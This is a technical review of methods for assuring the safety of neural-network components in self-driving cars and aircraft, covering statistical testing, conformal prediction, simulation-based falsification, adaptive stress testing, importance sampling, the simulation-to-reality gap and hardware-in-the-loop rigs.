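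Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to specify only part of a prior. Zhao and colleagues assume only that the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the car meets an engineering goal ε, which they set at a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. Many priors fit this assumption, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that this worst-case prior is a cautious interpretation of the evidence and need not match what the assessor believes.

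To support a claim that the death rate is at most p, the worst case puts the 90 per cent exactly at ε and the other 10 per cent just above p, because testing is least likely to expose a car that only just misses the standard. After n miles without a death, the odds that the claim is true are:

odds after the test = odds before the test × e^((p − ε)n)

An assessor who starts with 90 per cent confidence in the goal has odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95 per cent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. With p equal to the human rate, this takes 69 million miles instead of 275 million. An assessor who starts with 10 per cent confidence needs 476 million miles.

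The reduction of about 200 million miles therefore comes from the 90 per cent figure, which somebody has to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, and on how often similar verified systems later turned out to be fault-free. Proofs would then contribute to the statistics, but a proof with a wrong assumption about the brakes would make the assessor too confident and the road test too short.

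The method guarantees that the true confidence is at least the calculated one for every prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs, but only if those beliefs are correct. No amount of testing can support a claim that the rate is below ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates. The method also requires much more testing once deaths occur. After 43 deaths, an assessor with the same 90 per cent confidence needs 79 billion miles to show a death rate 20 per cent below the human one, compared with 5 billion by Kalra and Paddock's method.

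Poor records can also undermine the result. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. A log might show that the monitor made four errors in 50,000 decisions, but not whether it intervened needlessly or failed to intervene when it should have. They find that assessors who try to use such data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. They also warn that successive decisions are at best approximately independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, apply the conservative approach to that problem.

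### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction makes a promise about individual outputs instead of a failure rate. The network gives a set of labels, such as "pedestrian or lamp post", and the method guarantees that the set contains the right one with a chosen probability. For 99 per cent, it works as follows:

1. Collect 999 labelled images that the developers did not use for training.
2. For each image, calculate how badly the network did, for instance as 1 minus the score it gave to the correct label.
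3. Sort these 999 numbers from lowest to highest and take the 990th as the threshold.
4. For a new image, include every label for which 1 minus the score is at or below the threshold.

The reasoning does not depend on how the network works. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, its number is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 99 per cent chance of falling within the first 990, in which case the set contains the correct label. The images need only be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely.

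A car could use these sets by slowing down whenever "pedestrian" is among the labels. But the 99 per cent is an average over all images. If 5 per cent of the images show fog, the sets could contain the right label 99.9 per cent of the time in clear weather and only 82 per cent of the time in fog. On a coast where 30 per cent of images show fog, the average would fall to 94.5 per cent, so the sets would omit the right label more than five times as often as the guaranteed limit of 1 per cent. The basic method also needs an object to label, so it cannot help if the network never draws a box around the person.

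The National Academies committee says that developers need to calibrate such estimates to the conditions after deployment. This is sometimes easy. When a car predicts where a cyclist will go, the outcome is clear within seconds, and the car can adjust its estimates accordingly. For more complicated predictions, the committee describes current calibration practice as ad hoc.

### Using the same test twice

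Under the failure-free bound, an unsafe network has a 5 per cent chance of passing. Suppose developers try 20 versions on the same test set and keep one that passes. If each version's failure rate is exactly at the bound and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Real versions tend to make similar errors, so the chance is lower, but it can still be far above 5 per cent.

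The developers can correct for this by dividing the 5 per cent among the 20 attempts. This raises the bound from 3/n to about 6/n, so they need twice as many tests for the same claim. The correction works as long as they find out only whether each version passed. If they can see which images it got wrong, they can collect similar images, retrain the network and pass the test without improving much on anything else. The safest practice is for an independent team to keep a test set that the developers never see, and to replace it after use.

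### After retraining or a move

Even an untouched test set gives evidence only about the network tested on it. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), testing supports a reliability claim only if it uses the version of the software that the claim covers. On this strict view, every retraining resets the count of failure-free miles to zero.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the old evidence an assessor could keep. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the claim above. If the assessor is certain that version B is at least as safe, B needs no further testing. At 99 per cent certainty, B needs about 19 million miles, and at 80 per cent, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than A's because the assessor had strong direct reasons to trust A but trusts B only by comparison. A very long clean record for A can even increase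 the miles B needs, because it leaves little doubt about A, and almost all the remaining doubt is about whether B is worse.

The calculation is similar when the car stays the same and its surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven through a winter without failing and now has to drive in summer. In its example, difficult scenarios make up 14 per cent of winter driving and 9 per cent of summer driving. The paper uses this difference to support 90 per cent confidence that summer is no worse than winter. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure can then replace about 120 summer ones. The argument would not justify moving from summer to winter, and the paper leaves software updates to future work.

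Comparing a retrained network with the old one could help justify high confidence that it is no worse. Developers can run both networks on a million recorded images from the car's normal use. The new network can make a new mistake only where the two disagree, so if they disagree on 2,000 images, people need to check only those. This is much less work than labelling a million images, but it doesn't show how the car would behave after a different decision by the new network had put it in a different position.

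The car's design can provide another reason. If a monitor that uses no machine learning prevents most accidents, the whole car's failure rate may change little when developers retrain the network. Zhao and colleagues call this only a first approximation, because a new network makes different mistakes and the monitor may be worse at catching them.

### Very rare failures

None of these methods makes testing alone sufficient for very rare failures. A hundred cars running day and night collect a million hours in about 14 months. If none of them fails, the bound is three failures per million hours, which is 3,000 times the target of one per billion. Conservative Bayesian inference does not make this much testing sufficient either. An assessor who starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car meets the target would have odds of at most 9.01 to 1 after the 14 months.

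Nearly all the confidence in such a low rate must come from other evidence, such as a proof about a monitor or a simulation that makes rare events more frequent. The million hours can still test the assumptions behind that evidence. If the brakes are weaker than the proof assumes and this causes a failure once in 100,000 hours, the problem will almost certainly show up in that driving.

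## What can digital simulation show?

Developers can make a simulated pedestrian step in front of a car a million times without hurting anyone. They use such simulations to find situations in which the car fails and to estimate how often it would fail on the road. Both uses require a simulator realistic enough that the same failures would happen in reality. Estimating the failure rate also requires accurate probabilities for the weather, the pedestrians' behavior and everything else that varies between runs.

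### Replay, closed loops and simulated sensors

The simplest method is replay, in which developers run the network on recorded camera images and compare its output with human labels. Because the images are real, replay can show that the network misses a woman behind an umbrella. It can't show what the car would have done next, because the recording is fixed. Suppose the recorded car kept going at 10 metres per second, but a new version of the software would have braked at 5 metres per second squared. After one second, a car running the new version would be 2.5 metres further back and moving at half the speed, but the next image would still show the view from where the recorded car was.

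In closed-loop simulation, the car's actions change what happens next. After each braking or steering command, the simulator calculates the car's new position and speed, moves the other road users, and works out what the car senses from there. Developers can therefore find failures that build up over several seconds, such as braking too late or swerving from side to side. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that tests on fixed data and closed-loop tests can differ on which inputs cause failures.

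Some closed-loop simulators leave out the camera and give the planning software a list of objects with their positions. These simulators run quickly, but they do not test the pedestrian network. To test it, a simulator has to generate raw sensor signals, such as camera images or the points a laser scanner would return.

*Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) describes a simulator of this kind for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to a parking space after the driver gets out. A neural network detects objects in simulated camera images, and an emergency braking system acts on the detections. In one scenario, two pedestrians walk out from the parking spaces, and the nearer one may hide the other, who steps into the car's path. The network usually failed to recognise objects in the car park that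 were missing from its training images, such as animals. Esen and Liao trained and tested the network on images from the same simulator, so the tests are weak evidence of how it would perform with a real camera.

| Method | Failures it can reveal | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Objects that the network misses in real images | Anything that depends on how the car would have reacted |
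| Closed loop with a list of objects | Late braking, poor plans, bad responses to other road users | Missed detections, unless testers add them |
| Closed loop with simulated sensors | Missed detections and their consequences | Failures caused by details that the simulated signals lack |

The Department of Defense warns that testers may also miss important failures unless they run the actual software on its intended processor, which is a reason to include real hardware in the simulation.

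### Searching for a failure

Most random simulations of a good car are uneventful. Developers save time by searching for runs that go wrong, a method called falsification. They first need a number that shows how close each run came to failure, known as a safety margin. If the car must stay at least 5 metres from a pedestrian, and d(t) is the distance between them at time t, the margin is:

margin = minimum over t of (d(t) − 5)

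For distances of 20, 12 and 7 metres at three successive moments, the differences are 15, 7 and 2, so the margin is 2 metres. A negative margin means that the car came too close. The search then works as follows:

1. The testers choose what can vary and by how much. For example, the pedestrian may step out between 0 and 3 seconds after the start and walk at between 0.5 and 3 metres per second.
2. The simulator runs the scenario with one choice of these values and records the distance at every moment.
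3. The program calculates the margin.
4. An optimiser picks new values, usually close to those that gave the lowest margins so far.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the margin falls below zero or the testers run out of computing time.

Suppose the margin is 2 metres when the pedestrian steps out after 1 second. A delay of 1.5 seconds might reduce it to 0.6 metres, and a delay of 2 seconds to −0.4 metres, which means the car came within 4.6 metres of the pedestrian instead of keeping the required 5. The first two runs both pass, so a pass-or-fail result would not help the optimiser choose between them, but the drop in margin shows that a longer delay is worse.

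The optimiser can still get stuck adjusting the delay when the real weakness is a pedestrian who starts to cross and then turns back, a behaviour the testers may not have included in the search. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, explain that falsification can handle much larger systems than formal verification but generally cannot prove that no failure exists.

The margin also has to match the safety requirement. Esen and Liao's car must not collide with a pedestrian while it is moving. With the 5-metre margin above, a search would report a failure whenever somebody walked past the parked car, so the testers would need to count only the moments when the car is moving. They may also care about several things at once, such as the distance to other road users and the distance from the centre of the lane. The optimiser then has to look for runs that do badly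 on at least one of them.

### Writing scenarios as programs

Scenic is a programming language for describing scenarios to a simulator. *Scenic* (2018) introduced the language and used it to describe arrangements of objects, and *Scenic* (2020) added how they behave over time. A programmer specifies the features that matter and gives probability distributions for the rest. Each time the program runs, it draws a new scene from those distributions. A program of about 20 lines can generate endless varieties of bumper-to-bumper traffic.

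*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) includes a 14-line example program written in Scenic. The program places the car under test on a road, with a stationary car at a random point in the same lane, within view. The car under test follows its lane until the gap falls below a threshold, then changes lane. Scenic picks the threshold at random between 1 and 15 metres, with every value equally likely, so the lane change ranges from early and gentle to a swerve at the last moment.

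Scenic is built around probability distributions. Among other languages that can describe traffic, Paracosm has no distributions and M-SDL makes them optional, according to *A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving* (2020). Scenic's distributions make it easy to generate many versions of a rare event, such as a broken-down car blocking the road, an example suggested in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). But the programmer chooses the distributions. Real drivers don't choose their gaps evenly between 1 and 15 metres, so the crash rate in Scenic runs doesn't measure the crash rate of real lane changes.

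Records of real accidents can supply scenarios that a programmer might not think of. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to turn crash reports into Scenic programs, then generates 2,000 random versions of each crash while keeping its basic geometry. For crashes at T-junctions, nearly 90 per cent of the human assessors' ratings were "match" or "mostly match".

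*Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) reports a similar test on 20 groups of records. The generated scenario had all the right features for 17 groups. For the other three, one feature was wrong, such as the other road user's direction of travel. The groups covered 11 of the 14 types of scenario in the historical records, so three types were already missing before simulation began.

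The same system then adjusted 16 scenarios to make them more dangerous, and one round of adjustment reduced the smallest gap between the road users in 14 of them. This makes the tests more demanding, but each adjustment may also move the scenario further from the recorded accident, so the search needs some way to keep its scenarios plausible.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches a simulation for the most likely failure. It uses reinforcement learning to control everything random in the simulation, such as a pedestrian's movements or the size of sensor errors. A search that looks only for the lowest margin will find many cases like another driver swerving into the car at the last moment. Almost any car would crash in such cases, so developers learn little from them.

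At each moment, the algorithm chooses a disturbance x, and a probability model gives the likelihood p(x) of that disturbance. Among all the runs that end in failure, the algorithm looks for the one with the highest value of:

p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(xₙ)

Lee and colleagues turn this into a reward with three parts. A run that ends in failure earns a bonus. A run that ends safely incurs a penalty equal to the miss distance, so near misses score better than wide ones. Each disturbance adds log p(x), which is more negative for unlikely events. Suppose a pedestrian could end up in front of the car by suddenly sprinting once, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, or by slightly changing pace ten times, with a probability of 1 in 2 each time. The sprint adds −9.2 and the ten changes add −6.9 in total, so the small changes earn the higher reward, matching their higher joint probability of 1 in 1,024.

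In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The algorithm controlled each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of their position and speed. The car's driving software ignored anyone who was not yet in the road, and the algorithm used this to cause collisions. Koren and colleagues had deliberately chosen flawed software, so the experiment shows that the method can find a known kind of weakness.

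Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of a real safety system, the airliner version of ACAS X, which is a family of collision-avoidance systems for aircraft. The ACAS Xu networks in the earlier proofs belong to the version for unmanned aircraft. Lee and colleagues received the prototypes as compiled software and could not see its internal state. The method doesn't require access to that state, so it is also suitable for neural networks.

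The researchers simulated 100 encounters between two aircraft. Each began from a realistic position likely to lead to a near-collision, which they defined as passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The algorithm controlled what the pilots did when the system was not giving them instructions, and it ran each encounter 2,000 times. It found a near-collision in 18 of the 100 encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none. With three aircraft, the algorithm found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters.

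Several of the failures happened because the pilots took five seconds to respond to their first instruction, and the two aircraft crossed in altitude during that delay. The aircraft that the system had told to climb was now below the other one and climbed towards it. The algorithm also found cases in which three aircraft all received conflicting messages from one another, and the system told them all to follow the same climb rate. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

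Lee and colleagues chose starting positions that were likely to end badly, and the algorithm then chose the pilots' most unhelpful manoeuvres, so these results don't mean that ACAS X fails in 18 per cent of encounters. The researchers judged many of the failures to be extremely rare in practice. The algorithm may also have missed failures in the other 82 encounters, so the results don't show that the system was safe in them.

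They also used the method to compare ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS. They ran the two systems in parallel and rewarded the algorithm when ACAS X failed and TCAS didn't. Across 2,700 starting positions, it returned 28 such runs. When they reversed the roles, it returned 39 runs in which only TCAS failed. Developers could use the same technique after retraining a pedestrian network, to look for situations that the old version handled and the new one doesn't.

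Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing often finds failures that no car could avoid and keeps returning the same types. When they added knowledge about driving to the reward, the search found a wider range of failures. The results also depend on the probability model. Koren and colleagues assumed that pedestrians mostly keep a steady course, whatever the car does. If real pedestrians often hesitate when they see a car, the "most likely" failure in the simulation may not be the most likely one on the road.

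### Estimating how often a failure happens

Once the developers have found a failure, they need to know whether it will happen once a week or once a century. The direct method is to draw scenarios at random from a realistic distribution and count the failures. If the failure rate is p and the testers run n simulations, the relative error of their estimate is about:

1/√(np)

For an error of 10 per cent, np, the expected number of failures, must be 100. At a failure rate of one in a million, that takes 10⁸ runs. If each run lasts 30 seconds and the simulator works in real time, one computer would need 95 years and a thousand computers about five weeks.

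Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous conditions more common and then correcting for it. Suppose a car fails only when a pedestrian steps out late and the camera drops out at the same moment. Each happens in 1 run in 500, independently of the other, and the car hits the pedestrian in a quarter of the runs in which both happen. The failure rate is:

1/500 × 1/500 × 1/4 = 1 in a million

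The testers don't know the figure of one quarter, so they simulate with both events set to happen half the time. Both now occur in a quarter of the runs, and 1 run in 16 ends in a collision. To correct for the change, the testers multiply each failure by a weight, which is the probability of its conditions in reality divided by their probability in the simulation:

weight = (1/500 × 1/500) / (1/2 × 1/2) = 0.000016

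The estimate is 1/16 × 0.000016, which is again one in a million. But because failures are now common, the testers need only about 1,500 runs, instead of 100 million, for a 10 per cent error.

This saving depends on getting the probabilities right. If rain makes the camera drop out and also makes pedestrians hurry across the road, camera dropouts and late crossings are not independent. If the camera drops out in 1 in 50 of the cases where someone steps out late, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. More runs would not reveal the mistake. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that repeated simulations reduce sampling error but not errors in the model.

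Importance sampling also requires the testers to know roughly where the failures are. Suppose the car also fails once in 100,000 ordinary runs, with no late pedestrian and no dropout, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true failure rate is then about 11 in a million. Only a quarter of the 1,500 runs are ordinary, so the testers have less than a 0.5 per cent chance of seeing this failure. They would almost certainly report one in a million with an error of about 10 per cent, and be wrong by a factor of 11. Running many ordinary simulations as well is a sensible precaution.

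The ACAS X results show how much the choice of scenarios matters. Lee and colleagues quote the probability of a near-collision in three sets of simulated encounters:

| Simulated encounters | TCAS | ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 million | 2.2 per 10,000 | 1.7 per 10,000 | 20% |
| 75.2 million | 4.4 per 10,000 | 3.6 per 10,000 | 17% |
| 100,000 | 411 per 10,000 | 187 per 10,000 | 54% |

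The rate for ACAS X in the last set is over a hundred times the rate in the first, although the system is the same. ACAS X does better in all three sets, so the comparison between the two systems is much more reliable than any of the absolute rates. Similarly, simulation is more reliable for choosing between two networks than for predicting how many people a car will hit.

### Checking the simulator

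Testers validate a simulator by comparing it with reality in the conditions where they intend to use it. They can check the parts separately, for example by measuring whether a simulated car takes as long to stop on wet tarmac as a real one. But even if every part looks accurate, they need to know whether the remaining difference between the system's behaviour in simulation and in the physical world, called the simulation-to-reality gap, changes the result of a test.

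Suppose testers run 200 scenarios both in simulation and with a real car:

| | Real car passes | Real car fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated car passes** | 170 | 6 |
| **Simulated car fails** | 14 | 10 |

The simulator gives the right answer in 180 cases, or 90 per cent, but it misses 6 of the 16 real failures, and 14 of the 24 failures it reports do not happen in reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues call the missed failures false confidence and the wrongly reported ones false alarms. They want researchers to report both, because false confidence can leave a dangerous fault in the car, while a false alarm mostly wastes engineers' time.

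Learned components make validation harder because a network may react to details that people ignore. A person comparing a simulated street with a photograph will notice if a pedestrian has no shadow, but probably not that the road surface repeats every two metres or that the image lacks the faint noise of a real camera sensor. The network might depend on either, just as the bear classifier depended on snow. For this reason, the Department of Defense considers unknown features missing from a simulated environment particularly dangerous for machine-learning models.

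Making the images look better therefore doesn't guarantee a better test. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that better image quality may leave the car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error may reverse the result when the car is close to its braking threshold. Testers would do better to run the same network on matched real and simulated images and compare what it detects. They probably have to repeat this comparison after retraining, because the network may then respond to details it previously ignored, which can make an unchanged simulator less valid.

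Testers also have far fewer real results than simulated ones. The Department of Defense says its recommended methods for validating a simulator with sparse data don't work in regions with no real tests if the system's behaviour there may be highly nonlinear. Neural networks often behave this way. The department suggests building several simulators of increasing detail and using the detailed ones to check the faster ones. It adds that if a monitor can override the learned component, the monitor may need a detailed simulation while a rougher one is enough for the component.

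Recordings of real driving can help to check individual failures found in simulation. Kim and colleagues start with a Scenic program for a scenario in which the simulated car failed, then search a set of labelled recordings for real examples of it. A recording matches if the program could have generated its opening scene and allows what each road user then does. The developers then run the network on the matching recordings to see whether it fails there too. Kim and colleagues report that their search is more accurate than commercial AI models that interpret video, and orders of magnitude faster. If the search finds nothing, the failure remains unconfirmed, but the developers have learned that their data doesn't cover the scenario. Replaying a recording can confirm that the network misses a pedestrian, but not that the car would have hit her.

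Real tests can also correct a simulator's estimates. Lambertenghi and colleagues mention Sim2Val, a method that uses paired measurements and a statistical technique called control variates. In the simplest version of the method, testers might find an average margin of 3 metres across 100,000 simulated runs, then repeat 50 of those runs, chosen at random, with a real car. If the real margin is on average 0.4 metres smaller in those 50 runs, they estimate a real margin of 2.6 metres. If real margins typically vary by 2 metres but the differences between the pairs vary by only 0.5, these 50 tests are as informative as 800 real tests without a simulator. If the simulator matches reality poorly, the differences vary more and the benefit disappears.

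### How large is the gap?

The size of the gap depends on the simulator, the network and the purpose of the test. A simulator that is good enough for finding failures may be far too inaccurate for estimating how often they occur. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap in driving tests, and 94 per cent of them reported some kind of measurement or validation. But 89 of the studies did not test a driving function, so they could not show whether a discrepancy would change what a car does.

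The review sorts measurements into four families: what the sensors perceive, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and whether the outcome is safe. Only 61 studies used more than one family, and three used all four. Even those studies do not necessarily show how a flaw in an image leads to a wrong test result. Outsiders would often struggle to check the findings, since 80 per cent of the studies reported no public code, data or other material.

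Many researchers now try to close the gap with generative models, which learn what the world looks like from recordings. Of the 179 studies that aimed to reduce the gap, 41 used generated content. Fourteen used diffusion models, which can produce images, video or the paths of several road users. Twelve used GANs, mostly to make simulated camera images look more like real ones. Six used neural rendering, which reconstructs a recorded scene so that a simulator can show it from new positions. Neural rendering can remove one of the main limits of replay, because the car can brake earlier than the recorded car and still receive an image that matches its position.

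A generative world model can replace the whole simulator by predicting the next camera images from the previous ones and the car's actions. Its images may look very realistic, but the model is also learned and can fail in the same ways as the network under test. If its training recordings contain few people in wheelchairs, it may draw them badly or not at all. A pedestrian might also fade from the images when the car brakes, and the car would then pass a test it should have failed. A conventional simulator stores each pedestrian's position, but with generated video, testers may need another network to find the pedestrians before they can calculate a margin.

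Testers could look for such errors by finding the closest image the model can make to each recorded one, as Katz and colleagues did for the taxiing aircraft. But the results for those tiny runway images don't show how large the errors would be in video of a busy street.

Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that their counts show what researchers have published, not which techniques work best. They also note that an improvement over an older simulator does not make the remaining gap acceptable. Using several simulators may help find failures, but agreement between them does not establish that a real car would behave the same way. For example, two world models trained on the same recordings could leave out the same pedestrian.

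## What does hardware-in-the-loop testing add?

Hardware-in-the-loop testing runs the driving software on the car's own computer, with its limited speed, memory and cooling, while still simulating the street. Developers usually run pure simulations on much faster computers, so a car can pass every simulated test and still brake too late on the road. Testing on the car's computer can reveal faults in timing, arithmetic and communication that pure simulation tends to miss.

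### From the simulated street to the brakes and back

A rig for the car with automatic braking repeats five steps:

1. The simulator calculates where everything is and draws what the car's camera would see.
2. The rig sends this image to the car's computer in the format that the real camera uses.
3. The computer runs the pedestrian network and the braking code.
4. If the code commands braking, the rig reads the command from the cable that would normally lead to the brakes.
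5. The simulator calculates how much the car slows, moves everything forward and draws the next image.

Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) describe such a rig in *FaultGene*. A workstation runs the driving simulator CARLA and, ten times a second, sends images from three or six simulated cameras to an NVIDIA Jetson, a small computer made for vehicles and robots. The Jetson runs the driving software and returns control commands 100 times a second.

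In software-in-the-loop testing, the same loop runs without the car's hardware, often on a single desktop computer. This is cheaper, and developers can run many copies at once. But the simulator often pauses while the driving software calculates, so a network that needs 300 milliseconds per image does as well as one that needs 30. On a rig, the simulator should keep running while the car's computer works, so that a simulated pedestrian keeps walking during a slow calculation.

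Some rigs hold a whole vehicle. In *From Code to Road*, Wu, Kirchner and colleagues (2026) took the wheels off a Volkswagen ID Buzz and connected its axles to a dynamometer, a machine that resists the motor and the steering as a road would. The dynamometer measures how the stationary van responds, and a virtual copy of the van moves through CARLA accordingly.

| Set-up | What is real | What is simulated or replaced |
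|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | Driving software | Computer, sensors, vehicle, street |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Driving software, computer, sometimes sensors | Vehicle, street, usually sensor signals |
| Whole-vehicle rig | Driving software, motor, steering, brakes, internal networks, sometimes sensors | Tyres on the road, street, often sensor signals |

Wu and colleagues list the new sources of error at each stage. When developers move the software to separate hardware, timing and communication change, and the new computer may execute the program differently. Moving to the whole vehicle adds delays in its internal networks and the slow response of its motor, brakes and steering.

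Their set-up shows that using real hardware doesn't guarantee a realistic test of timing. While developing algorithms, they run CARLA in the mode that waits for every calculation to finish, on the stated assumption that hardware will not be the bottleneck. They also replace the van's central computer with a workstation that has a powerful graphics card, so a production chip might miss deadlines that the workstation meets.

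### Three metres

Suppose the network detects a pedestrian correctly on both the desktop computer and the car's computer, but takes 100 milliseconds longer on the car's. At 30 metres per second, the car travels another 30 × 0.1 = 3 metres before it starts to brake. If it decelerates at 5 metres per second squared, a car that would have stopped just short of the pedestrian now hits her at √(2 × 5 × 3), or about 5.5 metres per second (roughly 20 km/h).

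The average delay can be acceptable even when some delays are dangerously long. If the camera sends ten images a second, the computer has 100 milliseconds to process each one. Suppose it takes 70 milliseconds on average but misses the deadline once in 1,000 images, perhaps because a crowded street gives it more boxes to process. At 36,000 images an hour, it would miss 36 deadlines every hour. Testers therefore need to record the slowest responses and include the scenes that require the most processing.

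Heat can turn occasional missed deadlines into constant ones, because many processors slow down when they get hot to prevent damage. A calculation that takes 80 milliseconds at full speed takes 107 at three-quarters speed, and so misses the deadline for every image. A five-minute test in a cool laboratory may not heat the processor enough to slow it down. Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline*, ran a Jetson Nano in its highest-power mode to process images fast enough for a drone, and had to manage its heat carefully.

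How much a delay matters depends on the vehicle. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) describes a model car steered by a neural network. In a simulation, the car's developers delayed the camera images by up to 300 milliseconds, 11 times the delay they had measured on the real link. On the most sensitive of four routes, which has two turns in a row, the average steering error grew from 2.5 centimetres to 11 or 12 centimetres, but the car never left the route. Once developers have measured a delay on real hardware, they can easily study its effects in an ordinary simulation.

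Delays also arise after the computer sends its command. In *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025), a network that controls a drone's motors takes only 93.4 microseconds per calculation on the flight controller. The drone's position and speed largely matched the simulation, but the motor commands differed more. The developers suspect they trained the network with wrong values for how quickly the motors respond, and suggest measuring the response time on a test bench.

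### Lost images and faulty connections

Messages between a sensor and a computer can arrive late, out of order or not at all. Yuan and Kurdahi delayed camera images on purpose, and the rig treated any image that arrived too late for the network as lost. They then measured how often the simulated car completed each manoeuvre:

| Manoeuvre | 1% of images lost | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
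| Following another vehicle | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Turning through a large curve | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

At ten images a second, a 10 per cent loss means one missing image per second on average. The car still followed another vehicle successfully most of the time but failed almost half of its overtaking attempts. Testing the network on stored images would not have predicted this, because the network is just as accurate on the images that do arrive. The results don't show how often a production car would lose images, because the researchers chose the loss rates.

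The same rig can simulate a camera that has shifted in its mounting, or flip individual bits in the processor to imitate hardware errors. Engineers usually write these tests by hand, so Yuan and Kurdahi trained a language model to add a chosen fault to an existing driving scenario. For combinations of scenario and fault that were not in its training data, 96 per cent of its programs for the main driving system compiled, compared with 68 per cent for a model without this training. They estimate that the trained model cuts preparation time by a factor of 72.

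The generated tests reproduced the overall pattern but were sometimes too easy. With 10 per cent of images lost, the car completed 62.3 per cent of overtaking attempts in the generated tests, against 54.6 per cent in the tests engineers wrote. Developers could use the generated tests to look for weaknesses, but they would need to check the failure rates separately.

### A network with fewer digits

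Developers often train a network with 32-bit numbers and then convert it to 16-bit or 8-bit numbers so it runs faster on a small computer. The resulting rounding errors are much larger than the tiny ones that can invalidate a proof. If an 8-bit format divides the range from −1 to 1 into 256 steps, each step is about 0.0078. A weight of 0.003 becomes zero, and a weight of 0.005 becomes 0.0078. Most of these changes may cancel out, but if the car ignores scores below 0.5, it will miss a pedestrian whose score falls from 0.503 to 0.497.

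Jiang and colleagues found a fault of this kind on a rig. Their drone uses a neural network to find a printed marker on the ground, then lands on it. The rig combined a real flight controller and a Jetson Nano with simulated sensor signals. To process the required 30 images a second, the team converted the network with TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running trained networks quickly. The conversion approximated some layers, which slightly reduced accuracy, so the team had to fine-tune the network. The drone then landed within about 5 centimetres of the marker under standard conditions.

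This documented fault in a learned component appeared when the developers prepared the component for its target hardware. They don't report how much accuracy the network lost, and they could probably have found the loss by running the converted network on stored images. The rig also let them check whether the converted network was accurate and fast enough to land the drone.

The best way to isolate such effects is to run the same scenarios on both kinds of computer. In *Towards Robust Autonomous Landing Systems* (2025), an earlier study of the landing system, the developers first ran the landing software and the simulator on one desktop computer, using 100 scenarios. They then moved the landing software to the Jetson Nano, followed the same procedure and monitored the Nano's processor and memory. Cody notes in *Enabling SE for AI with Test and Evaluation Harnesses for Learning Systems* that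 testers can repeat software tests, at least in part, on the hardware.

### An interceptor with slow telemetry

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) describes a small aircraft designed to stop attack drones. Its developers discovered a timing mismatch in the system during flight testing. One network detects the target in camera images, and a filter estimates the target's position and speed. A second network, the policy, uses these estimates and the aircraft's own measurements to set the throttle and control surfaces.

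The developers trained the policy in a simulation that updated its inputs 40 to 50 times a second. But in earlier flights, the aircraft's software supplied telemetry, or measurements of the aircraft's motion, only 10 to 20 times a second. Van Hamersveld and colleagues call matching the two rates one of their key insights.

The team doesn't report how much the mismatch affected performance, because it did not compare the two rates with everything else unchanged. The early flights also had trouble detecting the target and keeping it in view, so a failure could have come from the mismatch or from these vision problems. To separate the two, the team replaced the camera detections with a virtual target at a fixed position. The aircraft flew through it in five of six attempts, but this success can't be credited to the faster telemetry alone.

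Slow telemetry could cause a miss. Suppose the aircraft is turning at 30 degrees per second. At ten updates a second, its recorded direction can be off by up to 3 degrees, which would place a target 50 metres away about 2.6 metres to one side of its true position. At 50 updates a second, the error is at most about half a metre. The team counted a pass within 3 metres of a virtual target as an interception, so the larger error would use up most of that margin.

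A hardware-in-the-loop rig would very probably have exposed the mismatch. The engineers could have connected the real flight controller to the onboard computer, run the flight software and counted the messages per second, without simulating a target. With a simulated target, they could have run the same interception at 10, 20 and 50 updates a second and compared the results. The training simulation could not reveal the fault because it always supplied data at the rate the policy expected.

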